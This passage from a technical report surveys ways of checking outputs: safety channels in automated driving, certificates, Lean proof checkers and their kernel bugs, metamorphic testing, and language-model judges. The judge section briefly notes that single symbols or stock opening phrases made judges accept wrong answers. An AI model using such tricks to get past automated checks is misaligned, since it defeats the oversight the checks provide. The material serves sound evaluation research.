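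In the researchers' simulations, a trajectory counted as safe if this time was at least 1.9 seconds. At 1.7 seconds, channel 1's trajectory no longer qualifies, but the car keeps following it. At 1.5 seconds, the car may switch to channel 2 if that channel has a safe trajectory. Channel 3, the least preferred, becomes available at 1.0 second. If there is still no safe alternative at 0.4 seconds, the car makes an emergency stop. If the obstacle is a false detection that disappears after a tenth of a second, the car doesn't react.

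Hanselaar and colleagues simulated missed pedestrians, wrongly placed objects, dangerous trajectories and ghost objects at speeds from 29 to 90 kilometres an hour. The Safety Shell was at least as safe as the other designs and let the car continue its journey more often. The simulations were simpler than real traffic, since every world model predicted movements accurately except where the researchers had introduced an error. The limit for unreasonable risk also reflected the experimenter's own judgment.

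A more recent design called Daruma works on the same principle. According to *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), it scores each channel's safety and switches to a safer channel instead of stopping the car whenever the channels disagree, so the car can continue normally if the trajectories are different but safe. Its success depends strongly on how good and how varied the channels are, because a dangerous trajectory can pass every test if every channel fails to detect the same pedestrian.

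### Safe commands that never reach the goal

Safety checks have to be combined with a check that the robot is achieving something, because a system that does nothing can pass them. A car that stays in its garage, for example, never follows a dangerous trajectory. Similarly, Powell and colleagues point out in their study of the rover's control software that a system that rejects every request for an activity never breaks a rule about when that activity may start.

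Checking commands one at a time can't detect a plan that misses a goal. Suppose a faulty plan makes the rover drive back and forth between A and B. Every drive is safe and every request succeeds, so neither the safety bag nor the plan failure detector raises an alarm, but the rover never photographs C. A plan analyser could reject this plan before the rover left, because it never reaches all the goals. But the analyser could still approve a plan that fails because the map is wrong or a photograph comes out black, and only a check of the actual results could reveal that failure.

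That check needs a deadline, since the rover might still take a missing photograph later. If the goal checker waits until dark to report that the photograph of C is missing, the rover can no longer take it. If photographing C and returning to base takes forty minutes, the checker has to report early enough before dark to leave those forty minutes plus the time a planner needs to find a new plan.

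## Certificates and relations between runs

A plan validator checks a plan by simulating it, so it has nothing to simulate when a planner reports that no valid plan exists. Simulating a plan also doesn't show whether a shorter one exists. Testers can still check such results without knowing the right answer. A program can supply a *certificate*, which is extra output that lets a simple checker confirm the main output. A tester can also run the program on two related inputs and check a relation that must hold between the outputs.

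### Checking a matrix product without recomputing it

Some quick checks need no extra output from the program. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test for matrix products. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) credits this test with pioneering the study of certificates in algorithms. A matrix is a table of numbers. To compute each number in the product *AB*, the program multiplies the entries in a row of *A* by the matching entries in a column of *B* and adds up the results.

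Suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). A program returns a product *C* with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), where the last number should be 50. Freivalds' test selects each row with probability 1/2. It adds up the selected rows of *A*, multiplies the sum by *B*, and compares the result with the sum of the same rows of *C*.

| Rows selected | Sum of rows of *A*, times *B* | Sum of rows of *C* | Error found? |
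|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| First | (19, 22) | (19, 22) | no |
| Second | (43, 50) | (43, 51) | yes |
| Both | (62, 72) | (62, 73) | yes |

A wrong product of any size passes a round at most half the time. To see why, suppose row *i* of *C* contains a wrong number and the coin tosses for all the other rows are already fixed. Selecting row *i* changes the difference between the two sums in that number's column by the size of the error, so the difference can be zero with row *i* or without it, but not both. After *k* independent rounds, the probability of missing the error is at most 1/2^*k*, which is less than one in a million for twenty rounds. A correct product always passes if the arithmetic is exact.

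For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, the standard method of multiplying them takes a billion multiplications, while twenty rounds of the test take about twenty million. *Maverick* (2026) uses the test to check language model calculations that a user has sent to another computer. It multiplies each row by a random number from a finite number system instead of tossing coins. If that system has two billion members, the chance that a single round misses an error is at most one in two billion.

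A matrix product has only one correct value, but Freivalds' test also works on a related task with many correct answers, finding two matrices *A* and *B* whose product is *C*. Doubling every number in *A* and halving every number in *B* gives another correct pair. Two correct programs may therefore return different pairs, and the test accepts both.

### Checkers that run the program again

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) defines a *program checker* in general terms. The checker receives a program's input and output, and may also run the program on other inputs. It must almost always accept if the program is right on every input, and almost always reject if the output it is checking is wrong.

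In one of their examples, a program compares two networks, such as road maps, and reports that they have different structures, meaning that no renaming of the places on one map would turn it into the other. Trying every renaming would take far too long, so the checker picks one of the two maps at random, copies it, and randomly renames the places on the copy. It then runs the program on the first map and the copy. The program should report "same" if the copy came from the first map and "different" if it came from the second.

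If the original report was wrong, the two maps have the same structure, and the copy doesn't reveal which one it came from. The program's answer will therefore be wrong half the time, however well it is written. After twenty tosses, the chance of missing the error is less than one in a million. The check requires no knowledge of how the program compares maps.

### Certifying algorithms

Blum and Kannan mainly wanted to check programs in their existing form. A *certifying algorithm* makes checking easier by returning a certificate *w* along with its output *y* for the input *x*. A checker examines *x*, *y* and *w*, and accepts only if *w* proves that *y* is correct. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) add that users must be able to understand why the certificate proves the result, because even a simple checker is little help if they don't know what its acceptance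 means.

One of their examples is dividing the points of a network into two sets so that every connection runs between the sets. Suppose the rover has two memory cards, and photographs A and B must be on different cards, as must B and C, C and D, and D and A. A program puts A and C on card 1 and B and D on card 2. The allocation is its own certificate, because the checker only has to confirm that each of the four pairs is split.

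Now suppose A and C must not share a card either. The program reports that no allocation exists and returns the cycle A, B, C, A as its certificate. If A is on card 1, B must be on card 2, C must be on card 1, and A must be on card 2, which is a contradiction. Any cycle with an odd number of steps leads to the same contradiction, so the checker confirms that the number of steps is odd and that each step is a forbidden pair.

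The program finds the cycle with little extra work. It puts A on card 1, then puts B, C and D on card 2 because they all conflict with A, and records A as the reason for each placement. When it finds that B and C are a forbidden pair on the same card, it traces both back to A. These two paths and the pair B and C form the cycle. Users need to understand only that an odd cycle rules out an allocation, not the theorem that every impossible case contains one.

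This kind of check works even when many answers are valid. If the photographs fall into ten separate groups with no forbidden pairs between them, the program can swap the cards within any group, so there are at least 1,024 valid allocations. Two correct programs that choose among 1,024 allocations at random will match about once in a thousand missions, but the checker accepts both outputs every time. It may reject a correct output, but only if the program has made a mistake in the certificate.

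The developers of LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, adopted certificates after one of the library's programs gave wrong answers. According to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019), an early release included a program that tests whether a network can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing, and it wrongly reported that some networks could not. From about 1995, the developers rewrote the library so that its programs return certificates. The rewritten test returns either a layout for such a drawing or a part of the network that makes one impossible. By 2010, nobody had found an error in any of the library's network algorithms for several years, despite heavy use.

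For some tasks, checking an output is complicated without a certificate. *Dominator Tree Certification and Independent Spanning Trees* (2012) gives the example of finding, for every point in a network of one-way links, the points that every route from the start to that point must pass through. The fast programs for this are complicated, but a very simple program can check their results with a suitable certificate.

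### Why "no" and "best" often need longer proofs

A program can prove that a task has a solution by producing one, but to prove that there is no solution, or none better than the one it found, it needs an argument that rules out all the alternatives together.

LEDA has such an argument for the problem of forming as many pairs as possible. Suppose ten people want to talk in pairs, and the members of each pair must share a language. Nine of them belong to three groups of three, each with its own language, and the tenth is an interpreter who speaks all three. A program returns four pairs. This is the maximum, even though ten people could form five pairs if they all shared a language, because every pair either includes the interpreter or lies within one group. At most one pair can include the interpreter, and at most one can lie within each group.

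The certificate consists of labels that divide people up in this way. Let *n*₁ be the number of people labelled as interpreters and *n*₂, *n*₃ and so on the sizes of the other groups. Then the number of pairs is at most

*n*₁ + ⌊*n*₂/2⌋ + ⌊*n*₃/2⌋ + ...,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the program's pairs reach this limit, no other set of pairs can be larger. There are 81 ways to form four pairs in the example, and the same certificate proves that all of them are optimal.

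LEDA's program for this task has 330 lines, and explaining it takes more than twenty pages. The checker has about thirty lines, and the developers considered it obviously correct. When researchers tried to prove it correct, they found that it never checked whether the pairs were allowed. It could have accepted four pairs even if the two people in one of them had no common language.

Some tasks have short certificates whether the answer is yes or no. Mehlhorn's slides *Certifying Algorithms*, which share a title with the survey, give the example of deciding whether a system of linear equations has a solution. If it has one, the solution is the certificate. The equations *x* + *y* = 3 and 2*x* + 2*y* = 7 have none. The multipliers −2 and 1 certify this, because adding −2 times the first equation to 1 times the second gives 0 = 1.

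Nobody knows how to find short certificates like this for every task. A *satisfiability solver* looks for values of yes-or-no variables that make every condition in a list true. Engineers use these solvers for planning and for checking computer chips. Suppose the conditions are "*p* or *q*", "*p* or not *q*", "not *p* or *q*" and "not *p* or not *q*". Whatever *q* is, the first two require *p* to be true and the last two require it to be false, so no solution exists.

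*A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) describes a simple proof system for these solvers based on *resolution*, which means combining two conditions to remove a variable. The solver writes its steps into a log, and a separate program checks each one. The check doesn't depend on how the solver chose the steps, so developers can make the solver as complicated as they like.

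The log may be enormous, though. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to find out whether the whole numbers from 1 to *n* can be divided into two sets so that neither set contains all three numbers of a triple with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. This is possible for *n* = 7,824, and a list showing which set each number belongs to fits in less than a kilobyte. It is impossible for *n* = 7,825, and the proof took up about 200 terabytes.

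Shortest routes have the same difficulty. Suppose one table gives the distances from several bases to several depots, and another gives the distances from those depots to several sites. A program has to find the shortest route from each base to each site through one depot. If the program names the depot it used, a checker can quickly confirm the length of that route, but cannot quickly confirm that no other depot gives a shorter one. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* notes that checking a table of such minimum distances seems much harder than checking an ordinary matrix product.

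### Two proofs of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematical proofs are also certificates, and computers now check some very long ones. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a *formal proof* as one checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step.

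On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude. It is about 17 million lines long. Five days later, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines. Comparing the two texts would not show whether either proof is correct, since one is more than 200 times as long as the other.

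Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that both versions of the proof prove the same five theorems, word for word, and depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel accepted every file of both versions, and six proof checkers accepted the short version in a five-hour run. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the long version fills about 62 gigabytes when written out for checking, but that the fastest checker checked it in three and a quarter minutes on a large computer.

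These programs can verify that a proof proves the theorem stated in the file, but people still have to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) treats checking the meaning as a separate requirement. The statement of the hypothesis comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully before the proof existed. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib.

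The statement concerns a function called zeta, written ζ. It requires that for every complex number *s*,

if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts the history of the other condition, *s* ≠ 1. In ordinary mathematics, ζ has no value at 1, but Lean's functions must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's definition happens to give about −0.977. David Loeffler's first formal version of the hypothesis left out the condition, and two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who describe the work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), later remarked that a value of 0 at that point would have made that version trivially false.

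A careless statement can look right. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample. The post also examines a collection of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 papers that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have assumed that it did.

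A valid formal proof also doesn't confirm a written proof of the same theorem. An AI system that translates a written argument into Lean may repair a mistake or replace the argument with another. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, did not correspond to OpenAI's written proof. The Lean proof is a certificate for the theorem, but anyone relying on the written argument has to check it separately.

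### Errors in proof checkers

Proof checkers can contain faults too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel and an independently written checker called nanoda both accepted the proof, but it was wrong. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the two programs had different faults. The kernel failed to check one part of a definition. Nanoda checked that part, but the expression there triggered a separate fault in nanoda. Nanoda's developers had fixed that fault a week before the kernel's was reported, so the latest version would have rejected the proof.

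Comparing outputs is useful here because the checkers all examine the same proof, which is either valid or not, so two sound checkers that reach a verdict must agree. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean's developers recommend several checkers in the hope that they won't share a bug. Two older checkers that Sutherland tried returned no verdict on the Riemann proof, which is different from rejecting it, because they didn't support one of its definitions.

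Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubted that this redundancy was worth the memory it used. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted, and compared the practice to towing a spare car that also breaks down. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system specialised in security had found several more faults in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This is good evidence that the second checker adds protection, although the faults were found by a deliberate search, not in proofs that people had relied on.

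Researchers have since built checkers that come with their own proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. "Consistent" means that it cannot accept a proof of a contradiction, as long as the set theory behind the consistency proof is itself consistent. A compiler bug could still cause a wrong verdict, so Breitner had an AI system translate con-leche into another programming language that uses a different compiler. Both versions accepted the short proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

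### Relations between runs

Most programs supply no certificate, and changing them to supply one may be impractical. In 1998, T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed *metamorphic testing*, in which a tester changes an input in a way that has a predictable effect on the correct output. A *metamorphic relation* is a relation that must hold between the outputs for the two inputs. The tester can check it without knowing either correct output.

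Suppose a planner has to find the shortest route for the rover. Let *R* be the set of routes it could take and *R*′ the set after someone removes a boulder. Every route in *R* is still open, so *R*′ contains all of *R*, and therefore

length of the shortest route in *R*′ ≤ length of the shortest route in *R*.

The tester runs the planner with and without the boulder and compares the lengths of the two routes. If several routes are equally short, it doesn't matter which one the planner returns.

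The relation depends on the requirement that the route be the shortest. Take the planner that always drives to the nearest remaining rock, and suppose A is 40 metres east of the base, C is 140 metres east and B is 50 metres west. A boulder between the base and B adds 20 metres to any drive past it. The rover drives to A first. From there C is 100 metres away and B is 110, so it goes to C, then to B and back to the base:

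40 + 100 + 210 + 70 = 420 metres.

Without the boulder, B is only 90 metres from A, so the rover goes there before C:

40 + 90 + 190 + 140 = 460 metres.

Removing the boulder made the route 40 metres longer. Both plans are still correct, because they photograph A before C and the rover's specification doesn't require the shortest route. A tester who used this relation would reject a correct result.

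Another relation holds for every valid plan, long or short. If the tester swaps the positions of A and C on the map, a sound planner must visit those two positions in the opposite order, because it must still photograph A before C. A planner that lacks this rule and chooses only by distance will visit them in the same order as before, which violates the relation. This test can reveal the missing rule even if the tester doesn't know the best route, but the tester must know that the order of A and C matters.

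### What a violation proves

If a relation follows from the specification, a violation proves that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but it doesn't always show which. Suppose the specification requires the shortest route, and the planner returns a length of 420 metres with the boulder present and 460 metres with it removed. If the rover can drive the first route and it is 420 metres long, the second output is wrong, because that route is still open after the boulder is removed. But if the planner added up the first route wrongly and it is actually 470 metres long, the second output may be right.

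A relation that holds is much weaker evidence. Suppose a planner lacks the rule about A and C but searches all six orders and returns the shortest. Removing a boulder can never lengthen its route, because the argument about *R* and *R*′ also applies to invalid routes. The planner will pass this test on every map and still send the rover to C first on some of them. A planner that adds ten metres to every length will also pass. Using several relations helps only if the fault can violate at least one of them.

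Metamorphic testing has found many faults in compilers, which translate programs into machine code. In *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (2014), Vu Le, Mehrdad Afshari and Zhendong Su compared what compiled programs did rather than their machine code. They ran a program on a particular input and deleted some of the instructions that were not executed. On that input, the shortened program should give the same result as the original. When the compiled versions gave different results, the compiler had usually made a mistake. In eleven months, this method led to 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers.

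Even here, the specification sometimes allows more than one result. The C language leaves the effect of some operations undefined, such as division by zero. If a test program performs one of them, the original and the shortened version may behave differently without any fault in the compiler. Testers therefore have to exclude such programs before they treat a difference as an error.

Rewording a question should not change a language model's answer when only one answer is right, as with the capital of France. This relation fails when the model is asked to name one part of the fire triangle, because "heat" and "fuel" are both right.

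A better relation allows for any valid answer. If the model answers "heat" or "fuel", the tester can ask in a new conversation whether that answer is part of the fire triangle, and the model should say yes. If it says no, at least one of its two answers is wrong. But a model that names smoke and then confirms that smoke is part of the triangle satisfies the relation, even though both answers are wrong.

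## Judging open-ended answers with a second model

A model that wrongly names smoke as part of the fire triangle may confirm its mistake when a tester asks about it, so developers often have a second model check the answer. They also use a second model when no ordinary program can check the requirements. A plan validator can check that step A comes before step C, but it can't check whether advice is sensible, a summary is fair or a design is easy to use.

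Suppose the rover's log records that the rover photographed A and B before its camera jammed, so it has no photograph of C. A language model has to summarise the log for visitors to the mission's website. One good summary might start with the jammed camera and another with the two photographs, and they might share no sentences.

### How a model judges an answer

The *judge* is a language model that receives the task, one answer and something to check the answer against. This may be reference material, such as the log, or a *rubric*, which is a list of requirements. The judge returns a verdict on the whole answer or on each requirement. A rubric for the summary might say:

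1. It says that the rover photographed A and B.
2. It says that the rover did not photograph C, and why.
3. It makes no claim that the log does not support.
4. A visitor who knows nothing about the mission can understand it.

The summary "The rover photographed all three rocks" fails the second and third requirements. The judge can detect both failures from the log and the rubric without seeing another summary. This check is therefore an acceptance test, and the number of good summaries doesn't matter.

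Unlike a plan validator, the judge can misapply a requirement, and the fourth requirement has no exact definition. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that choosing answers with such an approximate check raises their expected quality but does not guarantee a correct one. Vague instructions weaken the check further. When two judge models in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had to give each answer a single mark out of ten, even the worse answers in each pair averaged between 7 and 8.

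### Why one reference answer is not enough

In many benchmarks, the judge receives a reference answer *r* and decides whether the new answer *y* is correct according to *r*. This works when a question has only one valid answer, such as the capital of France. But a reference summary is only one member of *V*(*x*), so checking whether *y* matches *r* is another output comparison, with the reference as the second version. If the reference mentions the time of each photograph, the judge may reject a good summary that leaves the times out.

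A list of accepted answers helps only if it is complete. While developing *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), researchers noticed that many models gave the same valid synonym, which was missing from the answer key.

Having a model write the answer key does not solve this. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". On a scale where 1 is perfect, Qwen2.5 models of increasing size scored from 0.60 to 0.77 when they judged one word at a time, but only from 0.26 to 0.48 when they had to list every word that fitted. Letting GPT-5.1 reason first almost closed the gap between the two tasks, but no rule that simple picks out all the good summaries of a log.

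Judges don't always follow the reference answer either. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges become unreliable when the reference conflicts with what they learned in training. Departing from the reference can occasionally help. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) describes a question about the boy and girl in *The Cat in the Hat*. The reference answered the question of who plays the girl in the 2003 film, but the model answered that the two characters have no names. The judge accepted this answer, which the researchers considered correct under a more obvious reading of the question, but they still had to count the verdict as an error, the judge's only one in 30 verdicts.

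### What the judge knows and what it can look up

Without reference material, a judge has to rely on its own knowledge, which may be wrong or out of date. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well models find invented references in bibliographies. Models with older training data tended to flag every unfamiliar reference. On newer references, GPT-5.1's false rejection rate rose from 41.1 to 75.9 percent, while Claude Opus 4.7, which had more recent training data, had a rate of 7.3 percent. Access to tools alone did not fix this. With five tool calls, GPT-5.1 found more of the invented references than the dedicated program bibtex-updater, but it rejected genuine ones about nine times as often.

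*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a judge that uses web search only when its uncertainty score is high. The judge first gives a verdict and a score without searching. If the score is above a threshold, the system searches the web, adds the results to the judge's instructions and runs the judge again. If the second score is also too high, the system returns no verdict and leaves the answer to a person.

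Developers set the thresholds in a trial with known answers. For example, if they choose a threshold in advance and all 59 verdicts below it are right, they can be 95 percent confident that at most 5 percent of such verdicts are wrong, as long as later questions resemble those in the trial. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best weakens this guarantee, so Badshah and colleagues also give a stricter version that corrects for it. In their own trial, they labelled answers by comparing them with a reference, so a valid answer missing from the reference could count as wrong.

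The judge can split a summary into separate claims, such as "the camera jammed after the second photograph", and look for each one in the log. The model that wrote the summary should not choose the claims. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a verifier that passed all 42 of its own test cases but still failed in use, because the model it was checking had given it the wrong subproblems. A plan validator that takes its rules from the planner's domain model has the same weakness.

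### False acceptances and false rejections

Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy on questions with known answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collected these measurements from 58 studies. *VerifierBench* (2026) instead had 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, write programs to check whether an AI agent had completed a task. The table's first three rows come from *Checking the Checkers* and the last from *VerifierBench*.

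| Checker | What it checked | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with fixed rules | MATH-500 answers | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model | MATH-500 answers | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a small scoring model | Solutions, some with planted errors | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Programs written by 19 models | Agents' work | 4–21% | 30–79% |

Programs with fixed rules mostly reject right answers in an unexpected format, while language models more often accept wrong ones. A single accuracy figure would hide this difference. According to Gupta and Joshi, some judges have approved an answer that was only a colon. On average, single symbols and stock opening phrases made Llama-3-70B accept wrong answers 80.6 percent of the time and GPT-4o 14.6 percent of the time.

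More recent judges do much better when they are given the right answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models judge 600 answers to very difficult questions, each with a verified reference answer. On average, 96.5 percent of the verdicts were right. With short instructions, 81 percent of the mistakes were false acceptances. Long instructions reduced this share to 52 percent but hardly changed accuracy, so they mainly replaced false acceptances with false rejections.

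The 96.5 percent may be too high. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth when at least 90 percent of the 60 combinations of model and instructions agreed, which settled 553 of the 600 cases. A mistake shared by nearly all the judges therefore counted as a correct verdict.

Proofs are closer to open-ended answers, because one theorem can have many valid proofs. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, compared six models' verdicts with experts' grades. For each model, they averaged the share of correct proofs it accepted and the share of flawed proofs it rejected. The averages ranged from 76.6 percent for a small Qwen model to 87.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When told to check every step strictly, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but also rejected many correct ones.

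When a model grades open-ended answers against a rubric, its verdicts can only be checked against human opinion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three inexpensive language models on HealthBench, a set of chatbot replies to health questions. The models' verdicts on individual requirements matched the majority of human raters 70 to 80 percent of the time. Some of the mismatches may be reasonable disagreements.

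### When checking is easier than producing

*The Future of Facts* (2026) gives two reasons why checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Checking can take less computation, since a planner may have to search millions of orderings while a validator simulates only one. It can also demand less of memory, since recognising a name is usually easier than recalling it.

Neither advantage helps much if the judge solves the whole problem again. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions to problems with one right answer. The judges often worked out their own answer and compared it with the one given. On hard problems their own answers were often wrong, so they rejected correct solutions. Mistakes of this kind were involved in 39.1 percent of the false rejections on hard problems. On a task with several valid answers, such a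 judge could reject a good answer even after solving the problem correctly, because it had found a different solution.

Stronger models also make errors that are harder to find. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68 percent of the wrong mathematical solutions from a small Llama model but only 17 percent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models often contradict themselves, while stronger ones tend to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. A judge that works well today may therefore miss most of the errors made by next year's models. The judges tested are older models, however, and a newer judge might do better on the same solutions.

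Naik and colleagues saw that a judge can fail on such proofs in two ways. It may repeat the faulty argument and accept it, or it may supply a missing step itself and then treat the proof as complete. One of their remedies uses the second failure by telling the judge to repair the proof, then reject the original if the repair was more than trivial.

Whether checking is easier can also depend on the requirement. A judge can check a summary for false claims by looking up each claim in the log, but to check for important omissions it has to read the whole log and determine what matters, which is much of the work of writing a summary. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that models reviewing answer keys detected an added wrong answer six to seven times as often as a removed right answer.

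### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge may share errors with the model that wrote the answer, just as two models that answer the same question do. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most lenient judge in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, and at least 96.6 percent of its mistakes were false acceptances. The answers came from another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its leniency may be a sign of shared errors, but Gemini 3.7 Flash might be just as lenient with other companies' models.

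Judges also share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the 84 wrong verdicts in which Jev, a small model built to make such decisions, was most confident. Three language models judged the same cases and made the same mistake 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if their errors had been independent. The human raters disagreed on many of these cases.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such errors weaken a panel. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 items in each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI they chose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench the better of two answers.

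If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ]

independent votes. On MNLI the correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. However many judges with this correlation join the panel, it will never be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Accuracy of the panel | Accuracy of the best judge |
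|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

When all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02 percent. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items that people dispute. But even on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes. People share errors too, and Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth four to six independent votes on the same tasks.

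Developers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right verdicts. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "the rover photographed A before B" and "the rover photographed B before A". If two judges each accept both claims, both must be wrong about the false one. If this happened in six of 100 pairs, the judges would share errors on at least 6 percent of the false claims. The method misses cases where both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their verdicts are then consistent.

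### Voting on verdicts

Voting can be useful on tasks with many valid answers when judges vote on whether a single answer is acceptable. If three good summaries all differ, there is no majority among them, but three judges can vote on one of the summaries. They have only two possible verdicts, so correct judges will agree. This works only if the judges' errors differ enough.

Suppose each of three judges accepts 10 percent of wrong summaries. If their errors are independent, a majority will accept 2.8 percent. If all three accept the same 5 percent and their other errors are independent, a majority will accept 5.8 percent, so voting still helps, but much less.

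Developers can also change how many votes an answer needs to pass. If each judge accepts 10 percent of bad summaries and rejects 10 percent of good ones, and all errors are independent, requiring all three judges to approve lowers false acceptances to 0.1 percent but raises false rejections to about 27 percent.

Kohli's panel is still useful when developers don't know which judge is best, which is often the case. The nine judges' average accuracy on MNLI was 67.5 percent, so the panel's 72.0 percent was better than picking one at random. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product data for online shops, 21 combinations of models and instructions were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed each individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more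 than adding new instructions.

Varying the instructions can still help a single model judge proofs. Naik and colleagues had one model judge each proof twelve times, using eight sets of instructions, some strict and some aimed at particular kinds of error. They accepted a proof if at least eight of the twelve verdicts were favourable. On one set of proofs, this raised a small Qwen model's average score from 75.5 to 85.2 percent.

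A new judge can also make a panel worse. Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, took seven answers to each problem from one model, counted each as a right or wrong vote, and then replaced one of the seven votes with another model's. Counting the votes required the correct answers, so the experiment is not a method for everyday use, but the same arithmetic applies to seven judges that accept or reject a summary.

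Replacing one vote can change the result only when the votes are split four to three. Let *q* be the share of these close votes in which the majority is right, and *a* the new voter's accuracy on them. If *a* is the same whether the majority is right or wrong, replacing a randomly chosen vote changes the panel's accuracy on close votes by

(4/7) × (*a* − *q*).

The new voter therefore helps only if it is right more often than the existing majority on close votes. In Shu's first experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right on 86 percent of the close votes, while the majority of GPT-4o mini's answers was right on 44 percent. Adding DeepSeek's vote raised accuracy on those problems by 24.2 percentage points. When GPT-4o mini was instead the new voter, it was right on 55 percent of the close votes, while the majority of DeepSeek's answers was right on 75 percent, and adding its vote lowered accuracy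 by 11.2 points.

A voter can be accurate overall but unreliable on close votes. In a programming test, one model was right on 87 percent of all cases, about the same as the individual answers its vote was added to, but on only 5 of the 14 close votes. Adding its vote lowered accuracy on those cases by 24.5 percentage points, although 14 cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

When Shu repeated the mathematics experiments with an ordinary vote on the answers themselves, the loss shrank from 11.2 points to 0.9, which could be due to chance. A weak model's wrong answer usually matched no other voter's, so it could not win. But a verdict has only two choices, so every wrong one adds a vote to the same wrong side.

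## How often independent checks are wrong

An independent check doesn't need two answers to match, but it can still accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. Knight and Leveson ran their missile programs on a million inputs to measure how well voting works. Researchers have since tested independent checks in similar ways, starting with programs from the same experiment.

### Self-checks by 24 programmers

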